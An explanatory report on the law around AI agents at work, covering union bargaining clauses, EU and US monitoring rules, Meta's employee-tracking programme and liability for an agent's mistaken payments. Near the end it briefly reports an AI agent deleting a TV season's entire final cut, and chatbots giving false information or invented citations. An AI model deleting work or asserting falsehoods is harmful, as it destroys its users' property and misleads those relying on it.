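Politico's contract did not require the union's permission to introduce the tools, although Axios writes that Politico did so "without the union's permission". Politico could have launched both products lawfully by giving notice, bargaining for 60 days without reaching agreement and putting an editor in charge of the output. The guild won the permanent shutdown through the settlement, helped by two advantages that a clerk's union may lack: the mistakes were public, and its members were experts at spotting them.

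### Nurses, carmakers and dockworkers

In hospitals, the most useful clause would protect a nurse who overrides software. Nearly 15,000 nurses at private hospitals in New York City went on strike in January 2026, and their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said the contracts that ended the strike included safeguards on AI. Such a safeguard would help a nurse whose patient with heart failure triggers a sepsis alert only if it let her depart from the software's recommendation without discipline. A hospital could still discourage her by requiring a long written justification for each override, while accepting the recommendation takes one click.

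Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea wants a right of consent. In January 2026, after the company had announced plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot, in its factories, the union declared that not one robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. Hyundai planned to start in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union's contract does not apply. A company with several sites can often introduce a technology first where it faces the least resistance, then cite the results when negotiating elsewhere.

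Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract that bans fully automated terminals and equipment. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and threatened to strike again in January 2025. Reiber credits that threat with winning protections against forced automation. The six-year contract, which members ratified in February 2025, kept the existing ban and allows other new technology subject to job protections.

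The union's 2018 contract defined full automation as machinery "devoid of human interaction". That definition works reasonably well for cranes, because a terminal either employs an operator or does not, but it would protect accounts clerks much less. If an agent paid hundreds of invoices and a clerk only had to press a button at the end, the process would still involve human interaction, so the company could automate nearly all the clerk's work without breaking the ban.

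### Whether an updated agent is a new tool

Most notice clauses apply when an employer introduces something new. If a vendor only replaces the model behind an agent, an arbitrator who follows the ordinary meaning of "new tool" would probably rule that the company still has the old tool.

The union has a better argument when an existing tool gets a new permission. Suppose the payment agent could only prepare payments when the company bought it, and an administrator later allows it to send them. This changes the clerk's job without changing the program. Where a clause refers to effects on job duties, as Politico's does, the union can argue that the parties cared about how a tool affects people's work and that "new" should be interpreted accordingly. The company will answer that the clause uses the word "tools", and that the union could have asked for "tools and features". When the text is unclear,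 arbitrators often look at what each side said during negotiations, so the union's old bargaining notes may matter.

A similar problem arises when a publisher connects its journalism to another company's AI. In November 2026, Politico announced a test of software that lets subscribers to its energy service access its journalism from inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot (Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*). Subscribers can then have these tools summarise the articles, much as the Report-Builder did. The 2025 award suggests that calling the software a "beta" would give Politico little protection. But the guild would still have to show that the connection materially affects its members' duties or could lead to layoffs, which is harder when the AI belongs to another company.

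The union also has to find out about the change. The vendor tells the employer's IT administrator about a new model, if it tells anyone, and the administrator sets the permissions. Journalists in Tacoma could discover an undisclosed test by reading their own website, but a clerk may notice only that the agent has stopped asking her about small invoices, or that suppliers are complaining more. She can report this to her union representative, who can ask the company for the settings and the dates they changed. A contract could require the company to send the union the vendor's change notices, so that workers would not have to detect changes themselves.

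### A notice clause applied to the payment agent

For example, a company whose contract copies Politico's notice clause might plan to launch the payment agent on 1 March 2027. The agent will prepare payments, and each clerk will approve the 40 or so a day that she now enters by hand. The clause applies because the agent is a new AI tool and checking its entries all day is materially different from making them. The company must notify the union by 31 December 2026 and bargain in good faith before the launch.

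If the company says that the clerks' duties remain the same because they still "process invoices", the union can rely on the clause's other trigger, which covers tools that *could* lead to layoffs, even if the company hasn't decided on any. A business case that predicts savings from a smaller accounts department should be enough, and the union should ask for it as soon as it hears about the agent.

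The company might have three volunteers try the agent from 1 February and argue that a trial is not an introduction. The Politico award concerned tools that reached the public, so it does not settle whether a small internal trial counts as one. The union's argument is stronger if the volunteers use the agent to pay real suppliers, and stronger still if the company extends the trial to the whole department with no end date.

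In June, an administrator lets the agent pay invoices under $1,000 without approval. If 34 of the clerk's 40 daily invoices fall below that limit, she now approves six and learns about the others when something goes wrong. The union should argue that this change amounts to introducing a new tool. The purpose of the clause supports that argument well, but the wording supports it less, so the union could lose. In September, the vendor replaces the model and errors become more common. The union will probably lose a claim over this change under the notice clause, unless correcting the errors takes up so much of the clerks' day that their duties have clearly changed.

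As with a German works agreement, the union could remove most of the doubt by having the clause list model replacements and wider permissions as well as new tools.

The clerk should keep using the agent in the meantime, save examples of its mistakes and tell her union representative promptly. Contracts often allow only a few weeks to file a grievance. If she first notices in August that the agent has been paying small invoices by itself, the company may argue that the deadline passed in June. Under many contracts, the filing period starts only when the union knew, or should have known, about the change, so the union would have to show that nobody outside the IT department could have seen it.

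## Monitoring and data protection law when an agent watches the screen

An AI agent that works through an employee's screen also monitors the employee, because it captures what they have open and logs how they work. EU data protection law requires employers to justify collecting this information. US federal law mostly leaves employers free to collect it, though a few states require notice. In 2026, Meta began recording how its American employees used their computers, but did not record its European employees.

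### What the agent records, and about whom

The images can include other people's data as well as the clerk's, such as a colleague's email about a divorce or a self-employed supplier's bank details. These people did not choose the agent, and most don't know it exists.

Most companies send the images to the vendor, which runs the model on its own servers. The vendor may keep copies for a while to investigate faults or misuse. Its contract with the employer should say whether the vendor can train models on them.

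The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers any of this information that relates to an identifiable person. It treats the employer as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is normally a processor, which may use the data only on the employer's instructions. A vendor that trains its own models on the images is using them for its own purpose, so it generally becomes a controller too and needs its own justification.

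### Purpose and legal basis

The employer must first specify why it is collecting the data. "Paying invoices" is specific enough, and it justifies having the agent read invoices, but not having a manager use the same images six months later to compare how fast the clerks work. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a new use must generally be compatible with the original purpose. The employer has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards apply. Ranking the clerks would be hard to defend on this test because a clerk could lose her job over a low rank.

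The employer also needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. Consent makes little sense as the basis for a mandate, because an employee may withdraw it at any time. It must also be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer. Consent can work for a voluntary trial if employees lose nothing by leaving it.

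An employer may rely on the employment contract only for processing that the contract requires. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's users, the EU Court of Justice said that such processing must be "objectively indispensable". The clerk paid invoices for years without anyone capturing her screen, so screen capture is unlikely to meet that test, and a private employer will usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It must then show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the employee's interests do not outweigh its own.

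Processing data about health, religious beliefs or trade union membership needs a further justification under Article 9. The 2023 ruling creates a problem for whole-screen capture, because the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rule covers the whole set. A single doctor's note among the images could therefore bring all of them under Article 9.

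EU lawmakers may relax some of these rules. In May, *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) reported that the European Commission expected a pending package of amendments to "further clarify" how companies may use data to train AI. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, feared that the package would severely weaken workers' protections.

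### Necessity and the impact assessment

Necessity is often the weakest point in the employer's case, because there are less intrusive ways to run the same agent. The company could connect it directly to the accounting system, or give the agent its own account on a separate virtual machine, where the clerk's email never appears. If either would do the job at a reasonable cost, the company will struggle to explain why it needs pictures of her whole screen.

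In December 2024 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software took regular screenshots and counted employees as inactive if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of three to fifteen minutes. The company could dock their pay for unexplained inactivity. CNIL pointed out that someone in a meeting or on the phone is also working, and that screenshots can capture private emails and passwords. The company had not assessed the risks beforehand. The fine also covered its continuous filming of staff, with sound.

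An employer with a payment agent has a better argument than that company, because its agent captures the screen to do its task, not to check whether the clerk is working. This argument covers the few seconds in which the agent uses the image, but it is much weaker for a year of stored images that a supervisor can search by name.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and EU guidelines give the systematic monitoring of employees' workstations as an example. The employer must describe the system, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people concerned and how it will reduce them. Where appropriate, it must ask employees or their representatives for their views, though it need not follow them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before starting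 the processing. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example because an update lets the agent read chat messages.

The clerk has no general right to a copy of the assessment, but she can ask for one. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, an academic's analysis for the Irish broadcaster, notes that Ireland's Data Protection Commission will ask to see the assessment if someone complains. It also recommends that employees make access requests to find out what data the employer holds about them and why. Requests work better when colleagues coordinate them, because one person's records rarely show how the employer treats a whole department.

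### The right to object and the right to human review

When an employer relies on legitimate interests to justify monitoring, Article 21 of the GDPR lets an employee object on grounds relating to her particular situation. The employer must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. Her objection is strong if, for example, she is a union representative with members' complaints on her screen, and weaker if she simply dislikes surveillance.

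A worker whose objection succeeds may still have to work with the agent. The right to object covers the use of her personal data, so her employer could move the agent to a separate machine and still require her to approve its payments.

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR bars an employer from dismissing someone, or making a similarly serious decision about her, solely by automated means. Where the contract or her explicit consent permits such a decision, she can still insist on human review and contest the result. A manager's signature is not always enough to avoid this rule. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of several drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly"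 on it. The same reasoning could apply to a personnel department that mostly follows an AI-generated ranking of staff.

The payment agent, however, makes decisions about suppliers, so Article 22 gives the clerk no right to have a person check its payments, even if many of them are wrong.

### Works agreements and *Bărbulescu*

In Germany, works councils have a co-determination right over monitoring devices, but a council's agreement does not resolve the privacy questions, the EU Court ruled on 19 December 2024 in Case C-65/23, *MK v K GmbH*. While testing the personnel software Workday, the company had sent employees' data to its parent company in the United States. A works agreement allowed it to transfer certain items, such as names and work telephone numbers. The company also sent salary details, private addresses and tax numbers, and an employee sued.

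The German courts asked whether the parties to a works agreement may decide for themselves what data processing is necessary. The EU Court answered that the GDPR's employment rules let the parties write more specific terms but not lower the standard. The agreement must still satisfy the GDPR's general principles, including purpose limitation and necessity, and the processing must have a legal basis. National courts must be able to review compliance in full. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for losing control of his data.

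That sum will deter few employers, but the principle helps a clerk whose works council has approved more data processing than the GDPR allows. If the works agreement lets the payment agent store images of her whole screen for two years, she can challenge that term herself. The ruling also partly offsets the Hesse decision that a council cannot force an employer to accept data protection terms, because the employer must meet the GDPR's standard with or without them.

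The European Convention on Human Rights adds a minimum standard for all 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had asked a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions. It recorded his messages for about a week, produced 45 pages of transcripts that included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for private use. Although he knew that the company banned private use, the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life, and the majority wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero."

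The court said that national judges in such cases must ask whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand, whether it read the content of messages or only recorded that they were sent, and what legitimate reason it had. They must also consider whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards the employee had. An employer that announces "an AI assistant for invoices" without mentioning that the assistant captures private messages would have a weak case on notice.

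German courts sometimes refuse to hear evidence that an employer obtained by excessive monitoring. In July 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled for a web developer whose employer had used software that logged every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The employer had no concrete suspicion against him when it started monitoring, so it could not use the records to justify his dismissal. The same court has since been more willing to admit recordings from open surveillance that show deliberate misconduct, even if the employer broke data protection rules. An employee who uses the agent to make unauthorised payments to herself may therefore not be able to rely on the 2017 ruling.

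### What American employers may monitor

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting communications, but its exceptions cover most workplace monitoring. One party's consent is enough, and employers usually obtain it through a policy that staff accept when they start work. Courts also generally apply the Act only to communications captured during transmission, so a screenshot of an email that arrived yesterday may fall outside it. They have disagreed about whether the Act covers spyware that copies messages as they appear.

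An employer can still lose if it gives inadequate notice. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), the owners of an Arkansas shop suspected an employee of involvement in a burglary and recorded about 22 hours of her telephone calls. They had told her only that they might have to monitor calls. A federal appeals court held that this was not consent, and that they had listened to far more than any business reason justified. Employers today can avoid the consent problem by clearly disclosing monitoring in their handbooks.

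Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor telephone calls, email or internet use have had to give new staff written notice, obtain an acknowledgment and post the notice where employees can see it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. The law does not limit what employers may collect, and an employee who objects to the notice gains nothing by refusing to sign it. This is why the New Jersey employee who objected to webcam photographs every three minutes relied on disability law.

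### California's rules on automated decisions

California comes closest to the European approach. Since 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let employees of larger businesses find out what data the company holds about them and, subject to many exceptions, have it deleted. The company must also disclose why it collects data and collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Employees generally cannot sue over violations, so they depend on the state's privacy agency and attorney general to enforce the law.

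Under regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, a company must carry out a risk assessment before it uses software to infer employees' performance from systematic observation. Companies that were already using such software have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

The rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions, which include hiring, promotion, dismissal, pay and the allocation of work. The employer must give notice before using it and explain, on request, how it reached a decision about the employee. The employee can also opt out, unless the employer lets her appeal to a qualified person with authority to change the decision. For pay and the allocation of work, the employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology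 only for that purpose and the technology works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

An employer can also avoid these rules entirely by involving a person who understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Merely signing off on the output does not meet this standard, but an employee who did not see the decision being made will find it hard to prove that the manager fell short. The clerk cannot use the regulations to opt out of the payment agent, because it makes no significant decisions about her. The regulations would apply if the company let software use the agent's logs to choose which clerks to dismiss.

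### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026, Meta employees learned that the company was installing software named the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on its US staff's work computers. According to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, MCI would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted to teach its AI models to use computers as people do, for example by choosing from dropdown menus. MCI was a tool for collecting data rather than an agent, but Meta hoped to build agents with that data. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that he wanted those agents to "primarily do the work".

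When employees asked how to opt out, Bosworth said they could not do so on a work laptop. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone promised that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg later defended using employees rather than contractors by saying that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that his staff were more intelligent than the average contractor.

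Under the GDPR, Meta would have had to show that it could not get adequate data in a less intrusive way. Zuckerberg's argument is an attempt to show this, but there is a market for this kind of data. RTÉ's analysis describes a project in which Scale AI, 49% owned by Meta, paid clinicians up to $120 an hour to write diagnostic questions and rank AI answers. Meta could have paid volunteers to let it record their screens.

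Meta did not install MCI on European employees' computers. Carolan says this is because EU privacy law does not permit such surveillance, which is probably right, although no court or regulator had ruled on it. But Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported on 29 May that Meta had told staff it would capture any email or message exchanged with a US colleague who had the tool enabled, which would include messages from Europe. They also reported that MCI collected data from more than 200 applications and websites. Meta said it would "dissociate" the data from employees' identities, so it could not look up or delete an individual's records.

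Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that employees had written these messages to do their jobs and that feeding them into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither EU employees' data nor screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". That reply does not settle much, because the GDPR also applies to personal data that a company collects incidentally. Removing the user's name from a record does not make it anonymous if the message itself names the sender. The Irish authority had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June, according to TNW's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026).

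American employees had begun to protest by then. On 12 May they left flyers in meeting rooms and beside vending machines at several offices. The flyers called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited the National Labor Relations Act, which generally protects such flyers and petitions. TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that British colleagues had started a union drive. Meta was about to lay off around 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and many employees thought they were training their replacements.

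The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that Meta stop collecting the data. It complained that when employees asked which privacy reviews Meta had done, nobody produced a completed one. It also warned of breaches and unauthorised disclosure.

More than 1,500 people had signed when Meta made concessions in early June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI division, told staff they could pause the tool for up to 30 minutes at a time and request a full exemption, though he did not say who would qualify (TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* quotes his memo). He also promised the tool would use less battery power. Some employees had complained that MCI used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

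The programme stopped a few weeks later for another reason. On 18 June, Meta discovered that employees across the company could open data MCI had collected, and its first attempt to fix the flaw failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. According to an internal notice seen by WIRED, the flaw had exposed employee data in 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and performance data. Meta announced a pause on 22 June and said it had no sign that anyone had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth admitted that the tool had not met the standards in its privacy review.

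Twenty-six employees selected for layoff sued Meta in California in July. They allege that Meta used keystroke and activity data, among other measures, to decide whom to lay off, and that this disadvantaged people on medical or parental leave because they could not generate such data. Meta replied that people made the decisions, "not AI" (Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). If the plaintiffs prove that the data came from MCI, they will also show that Meta broke Stone's promise. The claims rest on leave and discrimination law because federal law has no general rule against using monitoring data for a second purpose.

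MCI was still suspended in mid-September, and more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition by then. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta had not cancelled it permanently but had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

### Why Meta stopped

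Business Standard attributes the suspension to both the data exposure and employees' resistance. The exposure was probably the main reason, since Meta kept recording through about two months of protest but paused within four days of discovering the flaw, and said it was doing so to investigate.

The protest did win the 30-minute pause and the option to request exemptions, since Kasriel wrote in the memo that Meta was responding to employees' concerns. It may also explain why Meta would make a revived programme optional, because Meta could fix a security problem by restricting who can open the files, without dropping the mandate.

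The law gave the most protection to Meta's European employees. It kept the software off their computers but did not stop it from capturing their messages. In the United States, labour law gave employees some protection when they handed out leaflets, but they had no clear legal right to refuse the recording. No court or regulator ordered Meta to stop recording.

Quartz (2026) reports that an employee filed the formal security report that led to the pause. Meta rated the incident level 2 on a scale from 0 (most serious) to 5 (least serious). An earlier petition had predicted a leak but had not stopped the programme. The security report described an actual leak and reached managers through Meta's existing procedure for security failures.

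### When lawful monitoring does not make an agent safe

If Meta restarted the programme with volunteers only, removed every name and secured the database properly, it would meet most of the privacy objections. An agent trained on that data could still choose the wrong supplier from a dropdown menu. Andersson told Carolan that privacy is a "woefully insufficient" basis for regulating technology at work, because Meta was less interested in individuals' behaviour than in pooling their labour to train its systems. Her concern is who benefits from the work, but privacy protections are also insufficient for safety.

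The clerk's employer could also follow the GDPR carefully by giving the agent its own account, limiting it to the invoice window, deleting the images after a day and forbidding managers to use the logs in reviews. The agent may still pay a fraudster's invoice with altered bank details. The GDPR requires accuracy and security only for personal data, and a payment of €40,000 to the wrong company may involve none. The impact assessment is more useful when a mistake would hurt an identifiable person. A hospital assessing an agent that reads patients' records should consider the danger of a wrong dose, but the GDPR gives an accounts department no similar reason to consider how often its agent pays an invoice twice.

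Some privacy measures can make mistakes harder to investigate. If the company deletes the images after a day, nobody can check in March what was on the screen when the agent paid a supplier twice in January. If it keeps them for a year, it can find the fault, but it also has a year's record of the clerk's working habits. A reasonable compromise would be to log the agent's actions and the invoices it relied on, without images of the rest of her screen, and to let only the people who investigate errors open the log.

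## Who bears the loss when a required agent makes a mistake

Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice, changes the bank details and emails it to the accounts department. A clerk's AI agent matches the invoice to an open order and pays $40,000 under her login. The company must find out whether it still owes the supplier, and whether it can recover the money from the clerk or from the agent's vendor. It must also decide whether to discipline the clerk. Different rules govern each question, so a clerk who does not have to repay anything can still lose her job.

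### What the company owes outsiders

The supplier has delivered its goods and received nothing. Paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt, so the company will probably have to pay again. American courts sometimes shift the loss to a supplier whose carelessness made the fraud possible. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another dealer and wired about $736,000 to a hacker who had broken into the seller's email. A federal appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. A company whose agent accepts new bank details without anyone calling the supplier would have difficulty showing that the supplier was better placed.

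Vicarious liability matters more when a mistake harms someone who has no contract with the company. It makes an employer liable to outsiders for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. If the clerk carelessly approves an email in which the agent sends a stranger's bank details to the fraudster, the stranger can claim from the clerk's employer. Software is not an employee, so the rule does not literally cover a mistake that no person made. The stranger would then have to argue that the company itself was careless in setting up or supervising the agent.

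Companies have had little success in blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. The decision concerned a small claim and binds no other court, but a higher court would have little reason to disagree.

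California adopted a similar rule in AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and defendants may still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The state's labour federation supported the bill, while the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

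The word "used" seems to cover the clerk as well as her employer. An outsider can sue an employee for her own carelessness, though few do, because the employer has more money. A Californian clerk who was sued could not argue that the agent had acted by itself, but she could still show that the company chose the approval settings or that the vendor's model misread the invoice.

### Whether the company can recover the money from the clerk

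English law lets employers recover damages they have paid for an employee's negligence from that employee, but they hardly ever do. In *Lister v. Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a driver reversed his lorry into his father, who worked for the same company. The father won damages from the company because it was vicariously liable for his son's driving. The company's insurer paid, then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the son had broken an implied duty in his contract to take reasonable care and had to repay the money. The decision was unpopular, and British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct. That agreement does not bind an employer that sues for its own uninsured loss.

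In *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly* (Summers, 2019), a Scottish employer sued an employee over payments she made to a fraudster. The case did not involve AI but comes closest to the clerk's situation. Reilly mainly chased unpaid debts for a Glasgow media company. In October 2015, while her managing director was on holiday, the fraudster emailed her in the director's name and asked for a series of payments. Reilly's line manager made the first, clicking past the bank's fraud warning, and then went on holiday too. Reilly made the others with the line manager's access codes and ignored the same warning. The company lost £193,250 and got back about £85,000. It dismissed Reilly and sued her for the remaining £107,984.

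The judge, Lord Summers, accepted that an employer can recover a loss from a careless employee, but rejected the claim. Reilly was junior, knew little about the banking system and could to some extent follow her line manager's example. She had broken her contract only by moving company money between accounts to cover the last payments, which nobody had asked her to do. She owed nothing for that because the loss was not a natural consequence of the transfer. If she had emailed for permission, the fraudster would have given it. An appeal court upheld the result in May 2021, according to the law firm Lindsays.

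A clerk who approves 300 payments an hour because her manager expects it could argue, like Reilly, that she worked the way her superiors did or wanted her to. She would be at greater risk if she had raised the agent's payment limit on her own initiative, which is roughly equivalent to Reilly's transfer between accounts.

Summers found hardly any reported cases of employers suing employees for damages. Another law firm, Thompsons Scotland, explains that ordinary employees are unlikely to have the money to pay. But a claim can do great harm even when it fails. The BBC's *Employee who fell for £200k email scam* reports that Reilly said she had been unable to earn a living for four years and had feared losing her house.

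German labour courts limit an employee's liability according to how much she was at fault. She owes nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, usually all of it for gross negligence, and always all of it for intentional harm. In 1994 the Great Senate of the Federal Labour Court extended this scale from dangerous jobs to all work done for the business. A court sets her share by considering factors such as her pay, the size of the loss, the risks of the task and whether the employer could have insured against them. The employer has to prove that she was at fault.

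Even gross negligence does not always make an employee liable for the full amount. In a 2010 case, a cleaner at a radiology practice tried to silence an alarm on a scanner but pressed the wrong button, causing about €31,000 of damage. The Federal Labour Court limited her liability to a year's pay, €3,840.

At 300 payments an hour, the clerk has 12 seconds for each. If the forged invoice looked genuine, a German court would probably find slight negligence at most. If the agent had warned her that the bank details were new and she approved the payment anyway, the court might call her negligence ordinary or even gross. The company's own failings, such as a setting that lets the agent accept new bank details, would reduce her share. If an outsider sued her directly, she could require her employer to cover anything above her share under the scale.

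California protects employees mainly through section 2802 of the Labor Code, which requires an employer to cover an employee's necessary losses when they result directly from doing her job or obeying the employer's directions. If the supplier sued the clerk, the company would normally have to pay her legal costs and any damages, and she cannot waive this right. Section 2802 does not deal with the company's own loss, but state wage orders forbid the company to deduct that loss from her pay unless she was dishonest, wilful or grossly negligent. The company could try to sue her under section 2865, which makes employees liable for "a culpable degree of negligence", but that would be hard to prove if she had 12 seconds to look at a convincing forgery.

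### Discipline for an agent's mistake

An American at-will employer can dismiss the clerk over the forged invoice even if she did nothing wrong. An employer that needs a reason to dismiss her will usually look at how she used the agent. Canadian lawyer Vanessa Lapointe argues in Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) that AI is an ordinary work tool and the usual principles apply. In her view, discipline is appropriate if an employee ignores the company's policy or passes on AI output without checking it. An employee who followed the policy, used judgment and double-checked is in a different position, even if a mistake got through. Lapointe also advises employers to investigate before deciding.

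This approach works well for someone who pastes a chatbot's invented figures into a letter, but it is harder to apply fairly to the clerk, because her company decides how much checking she can do. If its policy requires her to review every payment and its targets allow 12 seconds for each, she has to either break the policy or miss the targets. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Evolving AI Tools and Reliance in the Workplace* (2026) advises employers to keep a human decision-maker "ultimately responsible for all AI use". That is sensible if the person can change how the agent works, but if she can only press "approve", making her responsible mainly gives the company someone to discipline.

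In Britain, an employment tribunal would ask whether the company had investigated reasonably before dismissing the clerk. A reasonable investigation should cover the agent's logs and approval settings as well as her conduct. A no-blame clause in an American union contract may settle the matter in her favour. Reilly began a claim for unfair dismissal but discontinued it before the hearing, so no tribunal decided whether her employer had been entitled to dismiss her.

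Canadian HR Reporter cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees in which 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Lapointe cautions that blame is not the same as unfair discipline. The caution is reasonable because the figure does not measure how many employers took formal action.

### Whether the vendor pays

The company may try to recover the $40,000 from the agent's vendor, but standard software contracts usually make this difficult. They commonly disclaim any promise that the output is correct, exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. If the company pays $50 a month for each of its 20 clerks, that cap is $12,000, less than a third of the loss. The vendor can also argue that the fraudster caused the loss and that the company chose to let the agent pay invoices that listed new bank details.

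A large customer may negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability, or an indemnity under which the vendor agrees to cover certain losses. German law restricts such caps in a vendor's standard terms, even between businesses, and does not let the vendor use them to escape liability for gross negligence. A small American company that accepted the vendor's terms online will probably bear most of the loss itself.

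An outsider can sometimes bring a claim directly against the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that the software company's screening tools rejected older, Black and disabled applicants. K&L Gates' *Navigating the AI Employment Landscape in 2026* (2026) explains that a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may be liable as an "agent" of the employers that used its tools. The theory depends on discrimination law, so it does not help a supplier waiting for payment.

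The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) reaches vendors more widely. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer remains liable for defects it introduces through updates and cannot exclude its liability by contract. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by a court, the court must presume that the product was defective.

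The directive would not help the clerk's company, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial losses. A patient who received a wrong dose because of a defective agent could claim, as could a warehouse worker hit by an agent-driven forklift.

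The exclusion of professional data matters because agents can delete valuable work. An agent reportedly deleted the entire final cut of the next season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The directive would not compensate a production company for such a loss. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in other claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

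### Sanctions that an employer cannot take over

An employer can pay an employee's fine or damages, but it cannot serve her suspension or accept a reprimand for her. Lawyers have already faced this problem with AI. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in a lawsuit against Walmart after one of them used his firm's own AI platform to prepare a motion. Eight of the nine cases the motion cited did not exist. The judge removed the lawyer who used the platform from the case and fined him $3,000. The other two had to pay $1,000 each because their signatures were on a motion they had not checked.

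In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama lawyer added invented citations from ChatGPT to court filings. The judge disqualified him and two colleagues from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, because she found it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. A firm's AI policy can therefore help it avoid sanctions that its lawyers still face.

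An associate whose firm requires her to use an agent could argue that she was following instructions. A court may be more lenient for that reason, but being told to use the agent did not oblige her to file its work unread. Accountants and nurses face comparable risks before their licensing boards. Professional insurance may pay for their defence, but it cannot restore a suspended licence. Licensed professionals therefore have a particularly good reason to insist on enough time to check an agent's work.

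### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails. This protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe. News reports still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

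The clerk's position most resembles what Elish describes in aviation. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Once it has done so, only the pilot can be at fault. An agent that asks for approval before each payment divides responsibility similarly. If the clerk approves the forged invoice, the record will show that the agent worked correctly and that the clerk was careless.

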